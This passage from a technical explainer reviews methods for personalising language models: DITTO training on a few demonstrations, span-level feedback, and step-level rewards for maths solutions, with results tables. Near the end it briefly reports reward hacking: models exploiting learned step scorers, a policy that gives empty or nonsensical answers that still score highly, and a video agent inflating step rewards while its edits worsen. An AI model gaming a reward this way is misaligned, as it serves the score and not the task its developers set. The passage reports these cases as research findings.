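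Negative examples are easier to supply to a language model. The method of Shaikh and colleagues treats the model's own drafts as worse than the user's demonstrations, which closely resembles Eager's use of rejected predictions. Turvy could apply "not" only to features it could check in the text, such as a nearby comma, but the student can also tell a language model "not so formal". Maulsby's results suggest that the assistant shouldn't wait for her to volunteer this. It could ask, "Did you delete the greeting because you see her every day?" Even a wrong guess might prompt the student to give the real reason. However, Turvy's users were explaining patterns in a bibliography, and people may find it harder to explain their taste in prose.

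Teaching may also take less effort. SMARTedit's users had to stop and demonstrate a task, and they recovered the time only if they had many more cases to process. The student may already have a folder of emails to her advisor, and each is a demonstration that took no extra work. The emails are unlikely to meet the felicity conditions, since she wrote them to get replies, not to teach a model. She will have written some in a hurry, and others formally because she was asking for a favour.

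## Training on a handful of demonstrations

The obvious way to use the student's old emails is SFT, which raises the probability of every word in them. With only a few texts, a short run leaves most of the model's habits in place, and a long one makes it memorise the emails. SFT also doesn't show the model what to avoid, so it can make her own openings more likely without making "I hope this message finds you well" much less likely, because much larger training runs have made that habit strong.

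Shaikh and colleagues designed DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization) for this situation. The model answers the same prompts as the demonstrations, and DITTO treats the model's answers as worse than the demonstrations. It then trains the model on the resulting pairs, so the user doesn't have to compare answers.

### From seven texts to thousands of pairs

Suppose the student supplies seven emails, each with a prompt that it answers. With the settings that Shaikh and colleagues used, training goes as follows:

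1. Brief SFT on the seven emails produces a starting model. It stops at a training loss of about 1, when the model gives a typical token of the emails a probability of about 37 percent. Stopping there keeps the model from memorising them.
2. The current model writes ten answers to each of the seven prompts, 70 in all.
3. DPO updates the model ten times, using about 24 pairs each time.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with the updated model, for four rounds in total.

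The pairs come from a ranking. If D_E is the set of demonstrations and D₀ to D₃ are the answers from the four rounds, DITTO assumes that

$$D_E \succeq D_3 \succeq D_2 \succeq D_1 \succeq D_0$$

By the last round, this ranking contains 4,480 pairs of answers to the same prompt.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Share of training pairs | Pairs available in round four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Current model's answer | 70% | 70 |
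| Demonstration | Earlier model's answer | 20% | 210 |
| Later model's answer | Earlier model's answer | 10% | 4,200 |

The last figure is large because any of the ten answers from one round can be paired, as the preferred answer, with any of the ten from an earlier round. That makes 100 pairs for each prompt, and there are seven prompts and six ways to choose two rounds out of four. Training uses only a fraction of these. Its 40 updates draw about 960 pairs in total, including many of the pairs in the top row more than once.

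The thousands of pairs contain only seven emails' worth of information about the student, since the same seven emails win every comparison they appear in, but they add information about the model. If nine of its ten drafts open with a pleasantry and none of her emails do, the pleasantry is on the losing side of nearly every pair, so training lowers its probability. Anything her emails and the drafts share, such as the advisor's name, appears on both sides, so its effects roughly cancel. Training on a single pair still gives every word the same credit, but using ten drafts per prompt helps separate the model's habits from accidents of wording.

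DITTO includes the older answers to prevent overfitting. If it compared the demonstrations only with the latest drafts, it would lower the probability of those particular drafts and could let earlier faults return. Ranking later models' answers above earlier ones also gives the training data preferred answers other than the seven demonstrations.

The reference model in the DPO loss stays fixed at the SFT model from step 1. The loss depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference, and it flattens once the winner's probability has risen enough relative to the loser's. With a fixed reference, the loss keeps flattening over all four rounds. If the latest model became the reference each round, the flattening would start over, and the same seven emails would change the model as much in round four as in round one. SPIN, an earlier method for data sets with thousands of demonstrations,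 updates the reference this way.

### Can the model write better emails than the student?

DITTO is a form of imitation learning, in which a system infers what an expert is aiming for from the expert's behaviour. Shaikh and colleagues begin with two linked problems. One is to find a reward that scores the expert's answers above the model's own. The other is to find the policy that does best under that reward:

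$$\min_{r}\; -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D^{\pi}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi=\arg\max_{\pi'} J(\pi')$$

Here J is the usual RLHF objective, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The set of pairs is written D^π because it includes the policy's own answers, so it changes during training. The second problem has the same solution that DPO uses, which lets us write the reward in terms of the policy. Substituting this expression into the first problem gives the DPO loss on this changing set of pairs.

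SFT at best copies the student. Shaikh and colleagues adapt an earlier proof to show that DITTO can, in some circumstances, do better. Let π* be the best policy under J for her true reward, and π̂ the policy that training produces. The objective J(π̂) falls short of J(π*) by β times the divergence between the two policies. Adding back the penalty that J subtracts leaves the average reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] = J(\pi^{*}) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}) + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

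The model beats the demonstrator when its average reward is higher than that of the demonstrations. This happens, for example, if J(π*) is already higher than the demonstrations' average reward and training has brought the model closer to π* than to the reference policy.

Nobody can check this condition for a real person, because r is that person's unspoken taste. The condition also fits awkwardly with the ranking. Shaikh and colleagues put the demonstrations on top by assuming that they come from a policy that maximises the reward, which no other policy could beat. If the student's emails leave room for improvement, some of the model's drafts may be better than hers, and DITTO will label those pairs the wrong way round. The researchers acknowledge that the ranking holds on average but not for every pair.

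Such errors should be rare at the start, when the drafts are stuffy, and more common as the drafts improve. They may be one reason results got worse after more than six rounds, although Shaikh and colleagues suspect overfitting.

### The benchmark and the user study

The main benchmark used texts by 20 authors. Ten were students who had written emails and blog posts on controversial topics, and ten were journalists who had written news articles. Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, for each author on seven of their texts. They then had GPT-4 choose which of two generated texts was more like a real text by the author.

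The alternatives included zero-shot prompting, which gives the model only the task, and few-shot prompting, which adds all seven texts to the prompt. Each win rate below averages a method's results against the six others, so DITTO's 71.7 percent includes easy wins over zero-shot prompting.

| Method | Model | Emails and blog posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | Mistral 7B | 71.7% | 82.5% |
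| SFT | Mistral 7B | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| SPIN | Mistral 7B | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| Few-shot | GPT-4 | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| Few-shot | Mistral 7B | 46.9% | 40.4% |
| Zero-shot | GPT-4 | 31.9% | 19.4% |
| Zero-shot | Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 18.1% |

DITTO's lead was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with few-shot GPT-4 on emails and blog posts. On that dataset, DITTO did best for five of the ten authors and few-shot GPT-4 for three. The comparison with SFT is the most informative because both methods started from the same model and the same seven texts, so DITTO's average advantage of nearly 12 points must come from the extra pairs and how it trains on them.

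Given two texts on the same topic by different students, the GPT-4 judge picked the one by the right student only 82 percent of the time. It also scored outputs by their resemblance to a particular text, which isn't quite the same as scoring them by whether the author would like to send them.

Shaikh and colleagues removed parts of DITTO to see which ones mattered, using the emails and blog posts.

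| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.1% |
| No ranking of later models over earlier ones | 68.1% |
| No comparisons of demonstrations with older answers | 63.6% |
| All model answers sampled at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference model updated during training | 45.8% |

Fresh samples and a fixed reference account for most of the benefit. Ranking later models above earlier ones made little difference, and later models were not always better, since performance dipped slightly in the second round before rising again. Sampling ten answers per prompt gave win rates 21 percent higher than sampling two, but sampling more than ten added little. Additional demonstrations from the author helped less and less. Compared with a single demonstration, three improved the win rate by 11.9 percent and seven by 15.4 percent.

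The user study is closer to the student's situation. Sixteen people, many of them PhD students who were used to prompting, each chose four email tasks. They wrote two demonstrations for each of two tasks, usually by editing a draft from GPT-4, and on average changed nearly half of its text. For the other two tasks, they chose between emails from five methods without knowing which method had produced each email. In one method, participants wrote and refined their own prompt for GPT-4.

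DITTO won 68.8 percent of its comparisons, compared with 55.5 percent for SFT, 51.6 percent for few-shot GPT-4, 46.9 percent for the participants' own prompts and 27.3 percent for zero-shot GPT-4. DITTO's lead over each of the others was statistically significant. The study collected 320 judgements, so it compared each pair of methods only 32 times.

These results are better evidence than the benchmark because the people whose taste mattered judged the outputs. They also suggest that even experienced users find it hard to convey a style in a prompt. GPT-4 used words such as "greatly", "appreciate" and "message" more often than DITTO did, in stock phrases much like the opening that the student dislikes.

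The DITTO model picked up one participant's casual style from their demonstrations. GPT-4 had drafted an email to a friend that called a film "a mind-bending thriller", and the participant replaced it with a rambling message in slang and capitals about not understanding the plot of *Tenet*. When asked for an email about a recipe, the DITTO model wrote a chatty note about lentil bolognese, with an aside about not being sure how to spell it. Few-shot GPT-4 copied the capitals but overdid the slang, calling its dish a "bomb-diggity recipe".

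### Four demonstrations against 500 comparisons

Shaikh and colleagues also compared demonstrations directly with pairwise preferences. One of them wrote four demonstrations, two emails about an ice-cream social and two about a cancelled seminar. The same person then judged 500 pairs of answers from Mistral 7B. The researchers trained one model on the demonstrations with DITTO and others on up to 500 of the preferences with DPO.

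Five hundred choices between pairs of answers from the original model brought the result no closer to DITTO's. Choices between answers from a model already trained with SFT on the four demonstrations did help, but matching DITTO would have taken more than 500 of them.

The demonstrations show why the first set of choices was so unhelpful. The person began one by announcing that the group would "get some EYE SCREAM this weekend". The original model would rarely write like that, so nearly all of its pairs were two bland emails that this person would never send. SFT on the demonstrations moves the drafts closer to the person's style, so each choice then gives more information about that style.

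This is weak evidence of how many pairwise choices a demonstration is worth in general. One person supplied all the data, and their unusually playful style favours demonstrations. The final comparison used only 20 pairs of outputs, so chance could easily move a win rate by ten points. DITTO also had an advantage because its model wrote new drafts in every round, while the 500 choices were between drafts from a model that never changed. In the ablations, DITTO did 13 points worse when all the drafts were sampled at the start. A fairer test would let the person judge fresh drafts as the model improved.

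Still, the gap is large, and demonstrations probably take less effort too. At ten seconds per choice, 500 comparisons take almost an hour and a half, which is longer than most people need to write four short emails.

### What to rank below the demonstrations

DITTO ranks a user's text above anything the model writes. The student's emails may be better in tone, but not in everything else. If she wrote one of the seven in a hurry and forgot to name the chapter, DITTO will still rank that email above a draft that names it. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that the quality of the demonstrations affects how well DITTO works.

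DITTO may also work better when a person's demonstrations are consistent. The researchers had a language model rate how cohesive each author's demonstrations were, and the ratings correlated at 0.42 with DITTO's improvement over few-shot prompting. With no more than 20 authors, this correlation could be chance. The researchers suggest sorting a person's writing into sub-styles and training on each separately, which would keep the student's emails to her advisor apart from those to journal editors.

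The losing answers also determine what the model learns. Using the model's own drafts mostly shows it how the student differs from a chatbot, while using other people's writing would show it how she differs from other people. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) compared the two approaches on Amazon book reviews. Using other customers' reviews as the losing answers gave a ROUGE-1 score of 0.360, compared with 0.332 for reviews written by a language model. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in words between a generated review and the customer's real one. The result suggests that the model's own drafts are not always the best contrast, though it comes from a single dataset and word overlap is a crude measure of style.

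*CARD* (2026) combines the two ideas. It first adapts a model to a group of similar users, then ranks each user's real text above what the group's model writes for the same prompt. Both texts cover the same content, and the model's text already has the group's style, so the differences between them should mostly be specific to the user.

### Forgetting how to code

A model trained on one person's emails can lose other abilities. Shaikh and colleagues found that their models often refused to write programs, giving answers such as "I have no idea how to write code." One of these models solved 13 percent of the programming problems in HumanEval on the first attempt, while the original Mistral 7B solved 31 percent.

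The researchers had a simple remedy. DITTO can leave the original weights unchanged because it trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can switch on or off. For each request, the researchers showed the original model the demonstrations and asked it whether to use the specialised version or the original. The original model then handled all the programming problems, and the score returned to 31 percent.

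This test was easy because a programming problem is clearly different from a student's blog post. It would be harder to decide whether to use an adapter trained on emails to an advisor for emails to a landlord.

Another approach is to forget less in the first place. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) show the model a demonstration in its prompt, then use the resulting predictions to train the same model without the demonstration. This is a form of self-distillation, which trains a model to answer without extra information the way it answers with it. Because the model trains on its own answers, it should lose less of what it could already do. Across several tasks, models trained this way learned new skills better than models trained with SFT, and forgot much less. The tasks involved skills and factual knowledge, so it's less clear how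 well the method would teach a personal style.

Training DITTO on seven demonstrations also took about 15 minutes, compared with two minutes for SFT, and every user needs a separate adapter.

### Stronger models with the examples in the prompt

Mistral 7B and the version of GPT-4 in these experiments both date from 2023. Later models are much better at using examples in a prompt, so these results may overstate DITTO's advantage over prompting.

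*Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two collections of writing and introduces a method called TICL. It uses DITTO's idea of contrasting the user's text with the model's own, but keeps everything in the prompt. The model writes a draft, compares it with the user's text and explains how the styles differ. If the draft isn't close enough, TICL adds it to the prompt as a bad example, along with the explanation.

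| Method | Wins against DITTO: emails and essays | Wins against DITTO: news | Wins against the author's own text: emails and essays | Wins against the author's own text: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO, Mistral 7B | – | – | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| Few-shot, GPT-4o | 42.5% | 76.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| Few-shot, Claude 3 Sonnet | 74.0% | 86.5% | 43.5% | 53.5% |
| TICL, GPT-4o | 53.0% | 82.5% | 31.0% | 28.0% |
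| TICL, Claude 3 Sonnet | 79.5% | 91.5% | 54.5% | 57.0% |

Putting the examples in Claude 3 Sonnet's prompt beat DITTO on both collections. Because DITTO used Mistral 7B, a weaker model, the result shows that a better model can matter more than training on the user's examples, but not that prompting is the better method. Someone choosing between a small model they can train and a stronger one they can only prompt may do better with the stronger one. Cho and colleagues suspect that Claude had already seen some of the news articles, so the emails and essays are the safer test.

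TICL worked poorly with Mistral 7B, which kept imitating the examples that the prompt labelled as bad. With the larger models, most of the benefit came from the explanations. When Cho and colleagues removed the explanations but kept the bad drafts, TICL lost about three-quarters of its advantage over few-shot prompting on the emails and essays. Explaining what is wrong with a draft seems to help much more than only saying that it is worse, at least in a prompt.

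A judge preferred some of Claude's imitations to the authors' real texts, which is a reason for caution, because an imitation can score well by being more typical of an author than the real text is. The judge's criteria also affect the results. *HyPerAlign* (Gârbacea and Tan, 2025) had a language model write up to ten statements about an author's style and personality, and put those in the prompt in place of the examples. GPT-4 with these statements beat DITTO in 97 percent of comparisons on emails and blog posts and 55 percent on news. But the judge for these results used the same statements as its criteria, so the win rates partly measure whether the model followed the statements. With Mistral 7B as the writer, the method won about 67 percent of comparisons on both collections.

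### How close the imitations get

An imitation can beat another method's and still not sound like the person. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave six models five writing samples from each of 400 ordinary people and a summary of what to write, then tested the results with a program trained to recognise each person's writing. The program's top five guesses included the right person for 80 percent of real emails, 60 percent of GPT-4o's imitations, and 29 percent of the emails GPT-4o wrote without seeing any samples. Blogs were harder to imitate. The program placed 96 percent of the real ones correctly but only 39 percent of the imitations.

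Adding examples helped little, as in the DITTO experiments, with accuracy hardly changing between two and ten examples. Choosing examples on the same topic as the new text lowered accuracy, from 69 to 36 percent on emails in a smaller test with three models. Wang and colleagues think such examples were too alike to show the author's range. This doesn't necessarily conflict with DITTO's better results on cohesive demonstrations, because a person can write in one style about many subjects. For the student, five emails to her advisor about different matters would probably be more useful than five about seminars.

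The difficulty persisted in newer models. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and others six reviews by each author to imitate. A separate model mapped every text to a point, placing similar texts close together. Most imitations clustered separately from the author's real reviews. Claude Opus came closer for some authors, but not consistently. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus have since had stronger successors.

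Fine-tuning a large model can work much better when there is plenty of training data. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitate celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same task, using a prompt with 20 excerpts and a description of the author's style. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

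The table shows how often they chose the AI passage. The figures for prompting follow from the odds ratios in the study.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

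Fine-tuning completely changed the trained writers' verdict. It was ordinary SFT, with no losing answers. An AI-text detector flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones, and clichés no longer explained readers' choices. So a model can lose its stock phrases without DITTO's comparisons if it trains on enough text. The two sets of passages aren't perfectly matched, because the prompted ones came from three models and covered 50 authors.

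General readers cared less about the difference, perhaps because they were judging other things. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), found that lay judges mostly cited flow and clarity to explain their choices, while expert writers discussed voice, imagery and syntax. Someone who wants emails that sound like her is closer to the experts in this respect, since she knows her own voice well.

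The amount of text made no clear difference to the results, but judging by the study's prices, even the smallest collection had almost a million tokens, well over a hundred times as much as seven 500-word essays. The study shows that fine-tuning can capture a style that 20 excerpts in a prompt do not, at a median cost of $81 per author. It leaves open how much of that benefit would remain with only a few emails or essays.

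Training small models on a person's writing still works better than prompting them with it. In *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared SFT on each author's past writing with putting five excerpts in the prompt. On Qwen3-8B, SFT did better on average across headlines, paper titles and tweets. For paper titles, its ROUGE-1 score was 0.461, compared with 0.372 for prompting. They also developed a method that estimates how SFT would change the model's predictions and applies that change as the model writes. On average, this method did slightly better than SFT, without storing separate weights for each author.

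Training and prompting can also teach different things. *InterviewSim* (2026) adapted Qwen3-8B to 100 people, using about 1,375 interview answers from each. Compared with putting 100 examples in the prompt, training raised similarity to the person's personality from 74.8 to 77.8 percent, but it also raised the share of answers that contradicted what the person had said from 13.8 to 16.6 percent. The student could reasonably use an adapter for how she writes and a prompt that gives the chapter, the request and the day of the seminar.

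## Marking the good and bad passages of an answer

The student's old emails show how she writes, but not what she objects to in a particular draft. She can show that by marking passages, such as the greeting and the wrong day, and labelling what is wrong with each. A developer has to convert these marks into rewards or pairs of answers before they can change the model's weights, and researchers have tried both.

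### A reward at the end of each sentence

In 2023, Wu and colleagues introduced Fine-Grained RLHF, which converts marks into rewards. Their main experiment used factual questions that came with passages from Wikipedia. Annotators read a model's answers and marked three kinds of error:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, which the researchers recorded for each phrase
- false or unverifiable facts, recorded for each sentence
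- missing information, recorded for the answer as a whole

A separate reward model learned each kind. The first two give a segment +1 if they detect no error and −1 if they do, and the third gives the whole answer a score for completeness. The reward for token t combines all three:

$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

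Here k is the kind of error, j is the segment, R_k is the score from the reward model for that kind, and w_k is its weight. T_j^k is the position of the segment's last token, and 𝟙 equals 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, so each score is added at the end of its segment. The last term is the usual KL penalty, applied token by token, and y_{<t} means the tokens before t.

Suppose the student's draft has three sentences, each a single phrase. With Wu and colleagues' weights of 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for facts, the rewards before the penalty are as follows.

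| Sentence | Relevance | Facts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pleasantry | −1 | +1 | 0.2 |
| What the chapter covers | +1 | +1 | 0.8 |
| The request, with the wrong day | +1 | −1 | −0.2 |

A sentence with no errors earns 0.8, so the first and last sentences fall short by different amounts and for different reasons. The reinforcement-learning algorithm credits each word mainly with the rewards that come soon after it. The penalty for the wrong day therefore has little effect on how likely the model is to write the sentence about the chapter.

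A smaller experiment, on toxic language, tested location almost by itself. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continued sentences that tend to draw out offensive text, and an existing detector scored the toxicity of the result from 0 to 1. One version of the model received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity score. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in the score that the sentence caused. If P_j is the score of the text up to sentence j, these rewards add up to

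$$(P_0-P_1)+(P_1-P_2)+\dots+(P_{n-1}-P_n) = P_0-P_n$$

The intermediate scores cancel, so the total differs from the single reward only by a constant. Both versions gave the same overall assessment of each text, but only the second had rewards that showed which sentence was responsible for it.

The researchers sampled four continuations of each prompt and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. These scores averaged 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. With sentence rewards, toxicity also fell in fewer training steps and the text remained more fluent. The researchers tuned each version separately, and the one with sentence rewards had a weaker KL penalty. The comparison is therefore imperfect, but it is still good evidence that locating the feedback can help by itself.

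In the question-answering experiment, the researchers trained T5-large, a small model, on either marks or pairwise preferences from the same annotators. The share of sentences without factual errors was 74.9 percent before this training, 78.1 percent after training on preferences and 81.6 percent after training on marks. Training on preferences made answers less relevant, while training on marks left relevance unchanged. These figures come from the reward models used in training, a measure that favours training on marks, but human evaluators found a similar pattern.

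Training on marks reduced the errors that annotators had marked, but people didn't clearly prefer the resulting answers overall. They favoured the model trained on marks in 30.5 percent of 200 cases and the one trained on preferences in 24.5 percent, with ties in the rest. Chance could easily produce that gap.

The model trained on marks also made fewer factual errors than a model trained with SFT on demonstrations (human-written answers) for all 3,853 training questions. Writing an answer took about 15 minutes, whereas marking one took only about 6.

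Separate reward models let a developer adjust the balance between qualities, but improving one quality can worsen another. When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, answers became more factual and 46 percent longer, but less relevant to the question. When they removed the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the source passages, because each copied sentence was true and so earned a reward.

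### Rewriting one marked passage at a time

Reward models need thousands of marked passages, far more than one person would supply. An alternative is to have the model use the marks to rewrite its answer, then train on the difference between the versions. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. It answered demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. The procedure was as follows:

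1. An annotator reads two answers to the same question and marks passages they like or dislike in each.
2. For each mark, they tick reasons from a list, such as "It's too wordy", and can add their own.
3. The model that wrote the answer rewrites the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. A program checks that each step makes only one local change.
4. Each version becomes the preferred answer in a pair with the version just before it.

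If the student marked the greeting, the slow second paragraph and the wrong day, there would be four versions of her email and three training pairs. The two emails in the last pair might differ only in the day, "Friday" or "Thursday". Such a pair largely avoids the credit-assignment problem of ordinary comparisons, and it includes wording the model might never have produced in an ordinary draft.

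The researchers collected 277 marked answers, which yielded 1,303 revision steps. They then trained the model in several ways and had four people compare the results on 40 new questions. From 263 of these comparisons they calculated Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

R_i and R_j are the two ratings. The last column below gives the 95 percent confidence interval for each method's difference from stepwise edits.

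| Training data | Elo rating | Difference from stepwise edits |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise edits, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | – |
| Stepwise edits, 277 pairs | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| Original answer against full rewrite | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Original answer against first edit | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Plain comparisons of two answers | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| None (original model) | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
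| SFT on the full rewrites | 1377 | −310 to −70 |

The stepwise model's lead of 169 points over the model trained on plain comparisons means it should win about 73 percent of the time. But the interval is wide, corresponding to win rates from 51 to 81 percent. A GPT-4 judge that compared answers to 138 questions gave it a larger and more certain lead of 253 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 81 percent.

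Splitting the rewrite into steps added little. Full rewrites scored only 22 points lower than stepwise edits, well within the margin of error, and the gap almost disappeared when both methods had 277 pairs. So the advantage over plain comparisons probably doesn't come from isolating a single change in each pair. A full rewrite differs from the original in about five places, but all the changes are meant as improvements, so rewarding them together does little harm. By contrast, two independent drafts, such as the direct email with the wrong day and the stuffy one with the right day, each have faults that the other lacks.

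The model trained with SFT on the full rewrites did no better than the original model. As in the DITTO experiments, the model learned more from the contrast between a better and a worse text than from the better text alone.

CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test how well language models would revise their own answers without human marks, as models did in Constitutional AI. Some of the benefit may therefore come from revising and not from the annotators' marks.

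### How long marking takes, and whether people agree

The full procedure, including marking, took 455 seconds per pair of answers, only 9 percent more than the 419 seconds for a plain comparison. Annotators marked about ten passages per pair and ticked nearly four reasons for each. This must have taken longer than the extra 36 seconds, so marking probably replaces some of the effort of deciding which answer is better. The answers were also long, and annotators had to read both carefully in either case.

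Each pair of answers also produced about ten training pairs instead of one, so each training pair took roughly a ninth of the time. CH-Wang and colleagues warn against relying on this figure, since ten small edits aren't necessarily worth ten comparisons. Wu and colleagues also found that the two kinds of feedback took equally long, about six minutes per question. But annotators spent those six minutes either marking and correcting one answer or making all six comparisons among four answers.

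These figures may not hold for short texts. The student can choose between two 60-word emails in a few seconds, so marking both and giving reasons could easily triple the time.

When four people annotated the same 100 items for CH-Wang and colleagues, their agreement on exactly which passages to mark and why was negligible. Their agreement on which answer was better was moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers point out that nobody had to mark every fault, so people who marked different faults didn't necessarily disagree. One annotator may mark a vague sentence and another a repetitive one, and each might accept the other's mark.

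Agreement depends heavily on how finely one measures it. The annotators in the 2023 study also rarely chose the same boundaries. But they agreed 83 percent of the time on whether a phrase was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. About half the phrases had such an error, so random guessing would have produced agreement of only about 50 percent. They agreed 92 percent of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error. Wu and colleagues therefore gave rewards for whole phrases and sentences instead of the exact spans people marked. Factual errors are also easier to agree on than matters of taste.

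When the student is training an assistant for herself, agreement between people matters less than whether she would mark the same passages again next week. Neither study measured whether people repeat their own marks.

### When near-identical pairs break training

When CH-Wang and colleagues used ordinary DPO to train a model on stepwise edits, its output sometimes degenerated completely because the two answers in each pair differed in only a few words.

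One known cause is that the DPO loss depends only on how much the winner's probability has changed relative to the loser's. Suppose training halves the winner's probability and divides the loser's by ten. The loss falls as much as if the winner had become five times as likely and the loser had stayed the same. The model is now less likely to write either version, so it must be more likely to write something else, which may be worse than both. The risk is greater when the two versions are nearly identical, because an update that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely too.

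The researchers tried four loss functions and chose the best for each kind of data. A version of anchored preference optimization, which other researchers had designed for very similar pairs, worked best for all the revised answers, and DPO worked best for plain comparisons.

Intermediate versions may also be worse than the ones before them. If the student's email has a relaxed new opening but keeps its stuffy second paragraph, it may read more awkwardly than the original, yet training will treat it as an improvement. CH-Wang and colleagues consider it an open question how best to train on revisions. They also tested only one 8-billion-parameter model, so they don't know whether the method would improve a leading model.

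### Marking the steps of a solution

Researchers have marked passages in mathematical solutions far more than in prose. A worked solution divides naturally into steps, and each step can be labeled correct or incorrect. Researchers call this process supervision, in contrast to outcome supervision, which judges only the final answer.

In the best-known study, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people labeled each step of a model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. They produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current reward model rated highly, because the reward model had missed a mistake in each one. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions in a similar way made labels about 2.6 times as useful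 as labels on random solutions.

A process reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct. Multiplying the estimates gives a score for the whole solution. For example, a solution with ten steps, each estimated at 95 percent, scores about 60 percent.

The researchers tested the model by having it pick the best of many solutions to each problem. It picked a correct solution to 78.2 percent of 500 competition problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct solution 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer.

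These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They used their large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller models on the same solutions. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. The researchers attribute this to easier credit assignment, especially on hard problems, because most solutions to those fail and the useful information is where they went wrong.

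They didn't use the step scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an attempt to do so and lists it among the project's failures. It gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale.
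- Models learn to exploit a learned step scorer, and retraining the scorer takes more computing power and complicates the process.

DeepSeek instead rewarded correct final answers. The two findings are compatible, because *DeepSeek-R1* also describes step scorers as good at ranking finished solutions, which is how OpenAI had used them. Ranking selects for high scores much less strongly than training does, because the model that writes the solutions is never trained on those scores.

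That problem remained when *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model using only rewards from step scorers. With a scorer trained on human labels, the model learned to give empty or nonsensical answers that still scored highly. With a scorer trained without human labels, the model eventually wrote a single step and stopped.

Newer methods therefore tend to give priority to the final result. In one experiment in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), researchers trained an AI agent to edit videos, rewarding both good steps and the finished edit. When the weight on step rewards stayed fixed, the step scores kept rising after the thirtieth update while the finished edits got worse. The agent may have spent so many of its turns on rewarded steps, such as inspecting the video, that it had too few left for editing. When the researchers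 reduced the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30, the average score was 0.568, little better than the 0.559 from training on results alone. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of the field, describes another approach, which rewards good reasoning about code only if the finished program is correct.

Developers can also avoid most of the human labelling. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes two alternatives. A model can judge each step, or it can finish the solution many times from that step. If six of eight attempts reach the known answer, the step scores 0.75. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a method that needs no step labels. It rewards a model for correctly predicting whether a solution is right, which makes the model better at checking individual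 steps.

These shortcuts mostly depend on a known answer. The student's email doesn't have one, so a person, or a model that has learned from that person, still has to mark matters of taste.

### Inferring which words mattered

Other researchers try to infer which passages of an answer are good or bad from ordinary pairwise preferences, without collecting more feedback. DPO gives every token in an answer the same weight, but a developer can change the weights.

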